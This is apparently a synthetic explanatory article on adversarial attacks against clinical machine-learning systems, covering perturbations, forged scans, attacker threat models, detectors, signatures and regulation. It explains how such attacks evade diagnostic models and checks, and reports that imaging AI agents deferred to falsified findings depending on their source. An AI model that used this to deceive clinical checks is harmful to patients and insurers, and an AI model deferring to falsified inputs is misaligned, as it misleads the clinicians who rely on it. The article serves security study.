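# Adversarial attacks on clinical decisions and the machine-learning checks that follow them

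## How a clinical decision is made and where machine-learning checks sit

An adversarial attack on a clinical decision is the deliberate manipulation of medical data, such as a scan, doctor's note or insurance claim, to cause a wrong diagnosis, wrong treatment or unjustified payment. Clinicians and, increasingly, machine-learning models analyze this data. These models are programs that learn from many past examples how to sort new ones. An attacker can therefore try to deceive the clinician, the model or both.

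Two early papers describe different attacks on medical images. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) built models that recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and skin cancer, and made all three fail with changes to the image too small for a person to notice. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) changed what CT scans showed by using software to add or remove lung tumours. The altered scans deceived both radiologists and a cancer-screening model.

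The clinical decision process runs from recording data about a patient to a diagnosis, a treatment or a payment. A downstream check is an automated test of the data, or of the decision, after the data have entered that process. Much of what a check can catch depends on where it sits, so it helps to follow one scan from start to finish.

### The path of one chest CT

A CT scanner takes X-ray images of the body slice by slice. A lung scan can contain more than 157 million points, each measuring how dense the tissue is there. Mirsky and colleagues worked out a scan's usual route through a hospital from the technical literature, commercial systems and their surveys of hospitals. A secretary enters the appointment, and a technician confirms the patient's identity and runs the scanner from a workstation. The workstation sends the scan to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system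 (PACS), which stores it. The file is in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and includes the patient's details and the scanner settings as well as the images. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, opens the file from the archive and writes a report. Many hospitals have a second system that tracks the order and sends the report to the physician who requested the scan.

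Suppose the report describes a large nodule, a rounded mass in the lung. Most nodules under 8 millimetres are harmless. Larger ones may be cancer, so doctors usually order another scan to check for growth, or take a tissue sample. The physician then proposes a treatment.

In the United States, insurers often get involved before treatment starts. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, distinguishes prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides in advance whether a plan covers the care, from claims review, in which it decides afterwards whether to pay and how much. These decisions depend largely on diagnosis codes, which come from a standard catalogue of diseases. Finlayson and colleagues add that insurers often demand a particular test result as proof of the diagnosis.

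| Step | What could change there | Models that may read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner workstation and network | The new image, or the identity attached to it | Software that speeds up imaging |
| Image archive | The stored file | Triage tools, nodule detectors |
| Radiologist's workstation | The copy on the screen | Nodule detectors whose results appear beside the scan |
| Report | The wording of the findings | Drafting tools |
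| Patient record and treatment plan | Notes, diagnoses, codes | Note-writing tools, software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy |
| Insurer | Codes, claims, supporting documents | Prior-authorisation, claims and fraud models |

Who receives an altered scan depends on which copy the attacker changes. If the attacker alters the scan before it reaches the archive, the radiologist and every model that draws on the archive receive the altered version. If the attacker alters only the copy on the radiologist's computer, a model that reads the archive still receives the true scan, and its output may contradict the radiologist's report. If the attacker alters only the copy sent to the model, the radiologist still sees the true scan.

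### Three questions a check can answer

A diagnostic check addresses the same medical question as the clinician, such as whether a scan shows a suspicious nodule. A manipulation detector looks only for signs that someone altered or generated the data, such as a patch of image noise that does not match its surroundings. A provenance check examines where the data came from and whether they have changed since. It needs a reference for comparison, such as a digital signature, which is a code that software computes from the file using a secret key. If the signed data later change, the code no longer matches them.

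The 2026 review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes detectors from provenance methods by when they are used. Detectors search finished content for traces of manipulation, while provenance methods record its history from an earlier stage. The review also cautions that a verified origin does not show that content is accurate. For example, a genuine scan from a known scanner can still be accompanied by a wrong diagnosis.

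Of the three, hospitals routinely use only the diagnostic check. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports on a census that every UK radiology department answered. In 2025, 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help find features of interest on scans. In the United States, Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that 90% of 43 health systems had at least partially deployed imaging AI. Even when a department has a tool, many of its doctors may seldom use it. HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* covers a 2025 survey of 708 radiologists in 50 countries, 57% of whom did not use AI routinely. A lack of products is not what limits use, since the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI devices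 had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, examined a diagnostic tool that their Boston hospital already uses to find, locate and measure lung nodules. Radiologists had the tool's output available when they wrote their reports. Across 650 consecutive scans, the output and the report agreed fully in 16.0% and differed on a nodule that could affect the patient's care in 52.3%. A senior radiologist reviewed the discrepant scans and sided with the original report in all but two. The 52.3% may be somewhat high, because the paper's illustrations count missed nodules of 2 and 4 millimetres as relevant to care, while its definition generally starts at 6. Even so, a radiologist whose reading differs from the tool's output has little reason to suspect tampering,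 because the two often differ on ordinary scans.

Hospitals can also place a diagnostic check at different points. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes simulations of three arrangements. The model can assist the radiologist on every scan, act as a backup that sends a scan back when it indicates a missed finding, or go first, so that radiologists see only the scans it flags. Only the last arrangement cut reading time, from a mean of 164 seconds to 143, and it also sent slightly fewer patients for further tests. But if an attacker hides a tumour so that the model doesn't flag the scan, no radiologist will see it.

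Insurers also run their own checks. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), summarised the answers of 93 US health insurers in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. Of the 76 that sell individual major medical plans, 52 (68%) used, planned or were exploring models to approve prior-authorisation requests, and 38 (50%) to pick out possibly fraudulent claims; the percentages are from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). These numbers overstate actual use because they include insurers that were only planning or exploring it, and the survey counted fairly simple statistical models as AI. The fraud models are the closest thing to a manipulation detector in regular use, but they look for odd billing patterns, duplicate claims and inflated codes. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues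 thought it "seemingly inevitable" that insurers would require algorithmic confirmation of some diagnoses. The prior-authorisation uses that insurers described in the survey partly match this prediction, since they include scanning medical records against clinical criteria but not analysing the image again.

Only 9 of those 76 insurers reported using, planning or exploring models to deny a request. KFF notes that several states let only a licensed professional issue a denial. These rules protect patients from automated denials but don't address automated approvals of false claims, which are what a forger who wants money is after.

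DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) provides for provenance checks by defining a signature that lets anyone later verify that an image is the one the technician or physician saw and approved. Signing is optional, since under the standard a system that handles signatures "may claim conformance" to the relevant profile. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) dates the first DICOM signatures to 2001 and reports that most imaging devices still did not support them almost two decades later. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, a study that tested radiologists on generated X-rays, recommends that hospitals add signatures and transfer logs, and a March 2026 press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) gives similar advice. These recommendations suggest that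 signing is still not routine in 2026. Detectors of manipulated images also appear to remain a research subject with no routine place in hospitals.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these checks are classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. A classifier usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and its operator sets a threshold above which the score counts as a positive result. A scan that scores 0.62 triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

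Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag. If a model flags 90 of 100 patients with cancer and does not flag 800 of 1,000 without it, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. The other 200 patients without cancer get false alerts. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. For lung nodules on CT, *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* reports that models find more than radiologists (sensitivity of 86–98% against 68–76%) but raise more false alerts (specificity of 78–87% against 87–92%).

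Researchers often summarize this trade-off with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two cancer scans score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy scans score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. A well-known lung-cancer model reached 94%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Paradigm of Lung Cancer Management*. The AUROC does not show how many errors a hospital will see at the threshold it picks.

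Two rates describe how well a check detects attacks: the miss rate, which is the share of manipulated inputs it passes, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of authentic inputs it flags. If a detector with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5% screens 10 manipulated scans and 1,000 authentic ones, it catches 8 of the manipulated scans and passes 2. It also flags 50 authentic scans, so only 8 of its 58 alerts, about 14%, are correct. That percentage is lower when manipulated scans are rarer.

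A machine-learning check's good score on detecting disease does not show how often it will miss a forgery. A nodule detector with excellent sensitivity is good at finding things that look like nodules, including forged ones.

### Perturbations and generated images

A perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes in order to alter a model's output, while the medical content stays the same. One common limit, for an image *x* and its altered version *x′*, is that no pixel may move by more than a small amount ε:

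|*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*.

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, ε might be 2, meaning that no pixel changes by more than 2 levels. The radiologist sees the same lungs. Random changes that small would rarely affect the model either, but the attacker calculates whether to brighten or darken each pixel to push the model towards the wrong answer.

Forged evidence changes the medical content by showing a finding the patient does not have or hiding one the patient has. Researchers make it mostly with image generators, and two kinds are common. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each round of training improves both, until the generator's images are hard to distinguish from real photographs or scans. A GAN can also fill a blank region to match its surroundings,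 so a fake tumour can look natural against a real lung wall. A diffusion model is trained to restore real images that have had noise added. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new image in many small steps. Some generators can also start from an existing picture. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* points to the risk that a person could turn their own normal chest X-ray into a plausible image of disease.

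### A tumour that was never there

Suppose someone adds a tumour to the chest CT before anyone opens it. The radiologist finds a mass and reports cancer, and a nodule detector processes the same altered file.

If the detector also marks the mass, the result is joint deception, in which one manipulated input leads both the clinician and the model to the wrong decision. The detector's output then appears to confirm the radiologist's reading, and the insurer receives a claim backed by matching evidence. If the detector does not mark the mass, the radiologist may well attribute this to the tool's usual unreliability. A manipulation detector would instead look for traces of forgery in the image. A provenance check would compare the file with what the scanner produced, provided that someone had signed the original before it was altered.

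Does a forgery that fools the radiologist also have to fool the model? When it fools both, which other checks would still catch it?

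## Who attacks, with what access and to what end

Depending on their goal, an attacker may have to deceive the radiologist, the model or both. A dermatologist who wants an insurer to pay for needless surgery may only have to get past the insurer's software, while someone who wants a politician to believe they have cancer must convince the politician's doctors. Security researchers describe an attacker's goal, access and limits in a threat model. A claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, holds only for the threat model used to test it.

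### Five parts and four attackers

A threat model for a clinical decision needs five parts. The aim is the wrong decision the attacker wants, such as an unneeded operation or a refused payment. The point of access is the step at which they can change the data. The attacker's knowledge of the target determines whether they can mount a white-box attack, which requires access to the model's internals, including its learned parameters, or only a black-box attack, which relies on the model's outputs or a stand-in model. The permitted change can range from a few brightness levels per pixel to an added tumour. The criteria for success are whose decision must go wrong, how often, and whether anyone may notice.

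| | Outsider in the hospital network | Patient or claimant | Clinician paid per procedure | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A false diagnosis for a chosen patient, or a ransom | A payout, sick leave or a hidden illness | Payment for unneeded procedures | Fewer procedures to pay for |
| Point of access | Scans in transit or in the archive | Answers, records and images they supply themselves | The image from the moment of capture, and the notes | Images and claims that arrive for review |
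| Knowledge of the target | Usually none of the model's internals | Little | The model's answers over many cases | Full if it runs the model, otherwise little |
| Permitted change | Anything a radiologist will accept as real | Anything the insurer will accept as real | Small if a person reviews the image | Small, because the clinic keeps the original |
| Success | The radiologist reports the false finding | The insurer pays, or the doctor signs the note | The insurer's model confirms the diagnosis | The model misses the disease and no appeal exposes it |

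Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 109 papers on the security of healthcare AI and asked 106 US health workers to rate how feasible attacks would be for different attackers. For altering the data that go into an AI system, the average ratings were 5.18 for cybercriminals, 4.58 for healthcare practitioners, 4.01 for healthcare organisations and 2.40 for patients, with higher numbers meaning more feasible. These are impressions from people who mostly do not run such systems, as only about 1% worked in healthcare IT administration.

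The low rating for patients probably fits hospital scans better than insurance claims. A claimant who sends an insurer their own copy of a scan needs no access to the hospital. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning System* describes fraud in which someone alters a CT image to show COVID-19 and collects insurance money. Patients also supply data directly in telemedicine, and Chang and colleagues suggest that some might distort their answers to get sick leave or avoid a stigmatized diagnosis.

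Clinicians have the easiest access, since they handle both the original data and the model's output. Chang and colleagues think insurers may have the strongest financial motive, but insurers have limited access to other people's models and would probably need an accomplice.

### Motives for altering a scan

Mirsky and colleagues list nine goals an attacker could pursue with a false scan: taking someone's job, swaying an election, removing a leader, sabotaging research, falsifying research, holding data hostage, insurance fraud, murder and terrorism. The motives are money, politics, ideology, revenge and attention.

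Most of these goals require adding signs of disease to a scan. A candidate for office who learns of a cancer may withdraw, whether or not the cancer exists. Murder requires removing signs of disease, so that the patient goes untreated. An extortionist could do either, altering a few scans and demanding payment to reveal which ones. In the insurance example, someone stages a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan, which Mirsky and colleagues consider very hard to refute.

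The researchers inferred these motives from what a false scan could achieve, and do not name any attacker who has acted on them. They also tested access, with a hospital's permission, and showed that they could intercept and alter its scans.

To achieve nearly all of these goals, the attacker has to convince a doctor. A diagnostic model matters to the attacker only if a conflicting result from it would make the doctor doubt the scan.

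### Is medicine unusually exposed?

Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks, mainly because of the money at stake, uncertain diagnoses, standardised images, similar models and slow updates.

Healthcare involves enough money to attract fraud. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on it in 2016, and by one estimate, medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Chang and colleagues cite a more recent case in which US prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over losses of $1.6 billion. But most fraud needs no machine learning. A doctor can bill for a service that never took place, or "upcode" by entering a diagnosis or procedure that pays more.

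An attacker has reason to perturb an image when an insurer relies on a model and blocks easier tricks, such as submitting a diseased patient's image in place of a healthy patient's. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs can be almost as individual as fingerprints, so software could catch the swap by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image would pass that comparison because it still shows the right patient.

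Uncertain diagnoses help an attacker hide. Specialists often disagree about an image, so someone who alters only borderline cases can expect a reviewer to find the model's answer debatable rather than suspicious. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues' comparison of an AI tool with radiologists' reports supports this premise, since the two often disagreed. But uncertainty does little to hide an added tumour of a centimetre or more, like those Mirsky and colleagues inserted. And if all of a doctor's borderline cases come out positive, the insurer may notice the unusual rate without looking at the images.

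Technicians take medical images from set positions and with set exposures, so an attack does not have to survive changes of angle and lighting, as an attack on a self-driving car would. But Chang and colleagues stress how much scanners, resolutions and patients' anatomy vary, and caution that a perturbation that works on one kind of image may fail on another. This variation hardly affects an attacker who alters one known file, but it matters more to one who wants a single attack to work across many hospitals. Standardisation can also help the defence, because a perturbation may stand out statistically when authentic images resemble one another.

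An attacker can build a stand-in for the target more easily when medical models are similar. In 2018, nearly all of the most successful published models for medical images started from one of a few networks trained on ordinary photographs. In the black-box attacks by Finlayson and colleagues, the stand-in had the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, as the target. The attacks succeeded, but the results don't cover attackers who have to guess the architecture. Finlayson and colleagues expected most makers to publish the architecture for transparency. A company may prefer to keep it secret, however, and Chang and colleagues include rivals who steal proprietary models among the likely attackers.

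As evidence of slow updates, Finlayson and colleagues note that most hospitals in 2013 still coded diagnoses with a catalogue from 1978, although its successor dated from 1990. The comparison is weak, because a new coding system affects every bill a hospital sends, while a new version of a model affects one product. The law also now lets device makers include a plan for future changes in their application for authorisation and make those changes without applying again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Even so, Chang and colleagues describe medical models as rarely updated.

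The five premises make a good case that attackers have motive and opportunity. They do not show that medicine is more exposed than, for example, banking, because the paper's main comparisons are with self-driving cars and the classification of everyday images.

### When the model checks the clinician

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate their argument with three hypothetical cases. In each, the model is used to check someone who has an interest in the result, so the attacker needs to fool only the model.

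US dermatologists usually earn a fee for each procedure. One in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Suppose an insurer responds by requiring a model to confirm from a photograph of the skin that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could perturb the photographs so that the model always gives that result. If the dermatologist chose borderline moles, a human reviewer would find little to object to.

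The second case is a drug trial. Researchers often judge a cancer drug by tumour burden, the amount of tumour visible on scans. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required trials to measure it with a model, a drug company could perturb the scans to guarantee a favourable result. The company could publish the scans, because nobody would see the changes. A successful cancer drug can earn more than a billion dollars, so the incentive is large. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* lists drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might manipulate medical chatbots and similar systems for their own ends.

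In the eye-surgery case, the attacker is an insurer that a government rule requires to pay for surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic eye disease. The insurer cannot change the rule, but it could perturb mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualify. The paper also describes an attack by an eye doctor, who places a computed pattern on the camera lens that makes an outside model read every image as diseased. A digital signature made at capture would not expose this, because the manipulation happens before there is a file to sign.

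The insurer's case is the least convincing of the three. An insurer that runs its own model can apply stricter criteria. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes a pilot programme in Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers Americans over 65. The programme refused three times to pay for a Seattle man's spinal injection, and he learned only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. These refusals required no tampering with his records. An insurer would have reason to alter images only if someone else ran the model and the insurer had to accept its answer.

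### How small must the change be?

Most laboratory studies of perturbations assume an attacker who can make only small changes, and *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* includes smallness in its definition of an adversarial attack. The usual limit, ε, is the most that any one pixel may change. The images within this limit form the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") ball around the original. For example, if an image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, and ε is 2, the ball includes the image 102, 148, 201 but not 100, 150, 203, where only one pixel has changed, but by 3. Finlayson and colleagues set ε at 0.02, about 5 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

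The attacker then looks inside the ball for the image on which the model does worst:

max *L*(θ, *x′*, *y*), over all *x′* in the ball

In this formula, *x′* is the altered image, *y* is the correct diagnosis, θ stands for the numbers the model learned in training, and *L* measures how far the model's answer is from *y*. The formula covers three parts of the threat model: the attacker's knowledge (a white-box attacker knows θ), the permitted change (set by the ball), and success (a high *L*). It omits the attacker's aim and point of access, so the same calculation can represent a dishonest dermatologist or a foreign spy.

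The limit lets researchers compare attacks on equal terms. It also keeps the medical content fixed, so any change in the diagnosis is the model's mistake.

A real forger, however, has no reason to keep changes within ε and only needs to avoid suspicion. The generator that Mirsky and colleagues built fills a cube 16 points wide, or 4,096 points, which is a tiny part of a lung scan. But it can turn air-filled lung into solid tissue, which greatly changes the values at those points. The change is far larger than any ε that researchers would call small, yet the result looks like an ordinary tumour to a radiologist.

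Small changes can also be conspicuous, so ε is an unreliable guide to what an expert will notice. Chang and colleagues report that this kind of limit produces square-edged waves on an electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and that these stand out from the smooth curve.

Finlayson and colleagues dropped the limit in a second set of attacks, which added a visible computed patch to the image. Such a patch suits an attacker who expects that no person will look at the image.

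Dropping the limit can also change what it means for the model to be wrong. A model that reports cancer when a perturbed scan still shows a healthy lung has misread the scan, whereas one that reports a forged tumour has read the scan correctly but is wrong about the patient. Training a model to ignore small perturbations offers no protection against forged evidence, because the model is supposed to respond when a tumour appears.

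### Attacks on record

Known attacks on healthcare differ from both kinds of laboratory attack. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) analysed public records from 2017 to 2024 on 25 attacker groups, 14 families of malicious software and 5 campaigns that had targeted healthcare. The groups included state-backed spies and criminals who use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. They mostly engaged in extortion, theft and long-term spying.

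The US health department recorded 1,710 security incidents in the year to October 2024, up 24% on the year before. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion. Radiology is also a target. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which covers new security guidelines from two US professional bodies, describes imaging departments as particularly vulnerable.

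Rahi and colleagues point out that threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations. About 39% of the studies in Chang and colleagues' review concern inputs designed to mislead a trained model. The health workers in their survey, however, most often worried that AI would make mistakes because of poor data.

Rahi and colleagues argue that the same groups could reach clinical AI with the methods they already use. Some of the links they draw between ordinary intrusions and attacks on AI come from MITRE, which produces two of the public catalogues, and the rest are the paper's own inferences. The records suggest that some intruders have plenty of time, since five documented campaigns lasted 517 days on average. They also show that intruders could get near medical images, but not that anyone has altered one to change a diagnosis.

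Firm public evidence of a malicious alteration is hard to find. AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 attack on a hospital trust in the east of England. In its account, someone perturbed an estimated 340 to 400 chest X-rays over about six weeks so that an AI screening tool would miss disease, while radiologists, who reviewed every case, could still read the images normally. If true, this would closely match the laboratory threat model. But the site is anonymous and names neither the trust nor the tool's maker. Without confirmation from the trust or a regulator, the story does not count as a documented case.

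There is similarly little evidence of attacks using forged scans. The HIPAA Journal's *Malware Alters CT Scans and Creates and Removes Tumors* reported that nobody was using Mirsky and colleagues' software in real attacks. Mirsky told a publication carried by JD Supra that tampering with medical images would probably become a more evident problem within two to four years. That period ended in 2023, counting from the paper's appearance in 2019.

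The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring. A successful forgery looks like a genuine scan, so the hospital may never report it. Security catalogues track intruders and malicious software, so they are unlikely to include a dermatologist who alters photographs on the clinic's own computer. Such fraud is more likely to appear in court files and insurers' investigations.

### What regulators require

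US law does not require threat modelling by name. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* sets out the maker's main duties. An application to sell such a device must include a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale. The maker must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, must provide updates and must list the device's software components.

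In its February guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), FDA asks device makers to do threat modelling. It also asks them to show how a device protects the authenticity and integrity of data, and to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The guidance is not binding, and makers may use another approach if it satisfies the law, but NSF (2026), a product-testing and certification body, counts threat modelling among FDA's core expectations.

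Advice on attacks specific to AI is less settled. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* summarises a January 2025 FDA draft that covers poisoned training data and inputs made to mislead a model. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber. Device makers can meanwhile consult AAMI CR515:2025, an industry document that gives detailed advice on threat modelling for machine-learning devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

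These duties fall on device makers, which leaves gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service, the legal definition of a device excludes software for a healthcare facility's administrative support and some software that only stores or transfers data. A hospital's billing software may therefore need no security plan under section 524B, even though a false claim would pass through it. The rules also do not require anyone to plan for attacks by insurers or clinicians, though a device maker may choose to include them.

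In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires device makers to manage information-security risks when developing software and to specify the protections it needs against unauthorised access. The AI Act of 2024 is more specific about attacks on models, calling for measures in high-risk systems against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. Neither law explicitly requires threat modelling. The AI Act's high-risk duties cannot apply to AI in medical devices before August 2027.

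## Must an input that deceives a clinician also deceive a machine?

An input can deceive a clinician without deceiving a machine, or the reverse, because the two often receive different information and reach their answers in different ways. Realistic forged evidence comes closest to an exception. If forged scans closely resemble authentic scans of sick patients, a model that reads only the scan will report disease in the forgeries about as often as it does in the authentic ones. A model that is better at finding disease will therefore be deceived by such forgeries more often.

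### What counts as deception

A manipulated input deceives a reader, human or machine, if the reader interprets the original correctly and the manipulated version incorrectly. An interpretation is correct if it matches the patient's actual condition, which doctors may learn from a tissue sample or years of follow-up. If the reader would also have misread the original, the manipulation did not cause the error.

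Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) counted this way for mammograms (breast X-rays) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained a model to recognise breast cancer, then used image generators to remove cancer from some mammograms and insert it into others. The model recognised 44 of 74 authentic cancers. The other 30 do not count, because it had already missed them. When the cancer was removed from the 44 recognised cases, the model read 42 as healthy, so removal deceived it 95.5% of the time.

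This rule is harder to apply to people, since a radiologist who has seen the original scan may remember it. Mirsky and colleagues gave their radiologists 60 altered scans and 20 authentic ones, and did not compare each reader's answers on two versions of the same scan. But the three radiologists and the model together made only one error in 80 readings of the authentic scans, so they would probably have read most of the altered scans correctly before the changes were made.

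A reader can also describe an image correctly but be wrong about the patient, as when a radiologist reports a convincing forged tumour. If software has removed a real tumour from the image, a model that still reports one has misread the image but is right about the patient. Most tests of medical AI score answers against the image or its label, which works as long as the image belongs to the patient and nobody has altered it.

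### Four possible outcomes

| Who is deceived | Clinician | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | Software adds a realistic tumour to a lung scan, and both report cancer |
| Machine only | Right | Wrong | Software subtly redraws a chest X-ray. The doctor's reading stays the same, but the model's changes |
| Clinician only | Wrong | Right | Software erases a growth from a picture of the bowel. The doctor finds nothing, but the model still reports it |
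| Neither | Right | Right | Software removes a tumour badly, and both still report cancer |

The tumours that Mirsky and colleagues added to scans are the standard example of an input deceiving both clinicians and a machine. The model reported cancer in all 30 scans, and each radiologist reported it in at least 29.

An input can deceive the machine alone. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw X-rays until a diagnostic model failed, in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. A clinician's reading stayed the same on 95.9% of the images in a test with one disease and on 73.8% in a test with many. These figures come from an initial assessment and record whether the reading changed, not whether it was right. The reading did change on about a quarter of the images in the test with many diseases, so some of the redrawing probably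 altered the medical content.

There is also more surprising evidence that an attack can deceive only the clinician. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested models that take an image and a question and answer in words. The researchers erased lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) and filled the gaps to match the surroundings. Specialists who did not know which images had been edited examined 36 of the edited images and did not report the lesion in 20. Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still reported it in 43.3% of their answers on those 20 images. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 56%, and more radiologists have yet to read them.

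These models were right about the patient, but possibly for the wrong reason. None of them reported a finding when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, so they were responding to something in the picture. That could have been a trace of the lesion that the specialists missed, the surrounding tissue, or the edit itself. The models also reported findings on 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited images without a lesion, so a hospital could not treat their disagreement with a doctor as a reliable sign of tampering.

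Attacks that deceive neither the clinician nor the machine attract less attention because they have failed. Mirsky and colleagues write that the altered scans fooled the model completely, but their results table shows that it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which they had removed it. Each radiologist found cancer in 2 to 4 of the 30. The totals do not show whether the model and the radiologists found it in the same scans.

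### The argument that both must fail

The case for "must" rests on three premises:

1. The clinician and the model read the same input.
2. Both aim at the same answer.
3. The error comes from the input's content.

Some inputs that deceive a clinician should also deceive a machine. Suppose a forged scan leads a radiologist to report cancer. If the radiologist read the scan competently and the false information is in the scan itself, a model given the same scan and the same task should make the same error. However, each of these conditions fails for some attacks.

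### The same scan, but different information

A chest X-ray examination often includes a frontal view and a side view. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares AI findings with those of radiologists, notes that most AI tools for chest X-rays use only the frontal view. A radiologist can check a doubtful shadow against the side view. Radiologists also have clinical notes and earlier scans, and Zhou and colleagues point out that these can quickly reveal that a patient's image has been replaced with an entirely different one.

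Even when a clinician and a model work from the same image, the model often receives a smaller copy. Zhou and colleagues shrank mammograms of up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels to 1,728 by 1,408, which keeps about 18% of the pixels in the largest images.

Extra information usually protects the clinician, but it also gives the attacker more to falsify. A forged letter about an earlier cancer might persuade a radiologist that a faint shadow is the disease returning, but it would not change the answer of a model that receives only the scan. Models that also read text lose this protection. Gurram and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which one model's accuracy on published medical cases fell steeply after researchers added a misleading case history.

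### The same task, but different features

A clinician and a machine can look for the same disease but rely on different parts of the image. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, tested this by blurring mammograms, which removes fine detail. Ten radiologists read 720 examinations, each at one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five neural networks read every examination at all nine levels.

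For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had no effect on the radiologists but made the networks worse at separating cancer from other cases. A significant share of the detail that only the networks used lay outside the areas radiologists found most suspicious. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, blurring made both radiologists and networks perform worse, so the experiment left open whether they use different features there.

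A forger who imitates only what radiologists look at might fail to convince a model that relies on other features. But training can change which features a model uses. When Makino and colleagues trained networks on blurred mammograms, blurring no longer reduced the networks' ability to separate soft-tissue cancers from other cases. A deception is more likely to work on both clinicians and a model if training leads the model to features that clinicians also use.

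### Errors that come from trust

Some attacks target the person reading a medical image and leave the image itself unchanged. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

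The mammograms contained no false information, so nothing in them would have misled a second model that read only the images. The drop may be smaller in real practice, because the suggestions came from a simulated product with unusually concentrated errors. The result is still a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence.

Machines may have a similar weakness if they take advice. In the pilot audit *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), AI agents stated their own reading, then received false findings and had to defend or revise that reading. How much they deferred depended on who had supposedly supplied the finding. A model that checks a clinician's decision is therefore better protected if it answers before receiving the clinician's answer.

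### When the argument does hold

The argument is strong when the attacker forges the scan itself and the model has nothing else to go on. Suppose the forged scans have the same distribution as authentic scans of diseased patients. This means that any kind of image, such as a scan with a 12-millimetre nodule near the lung wall, is equally common in both groups. Then:

P(model reports disease | forged scan) = P(model reports disease | authentic scan of a diseased patient) = sensitivity

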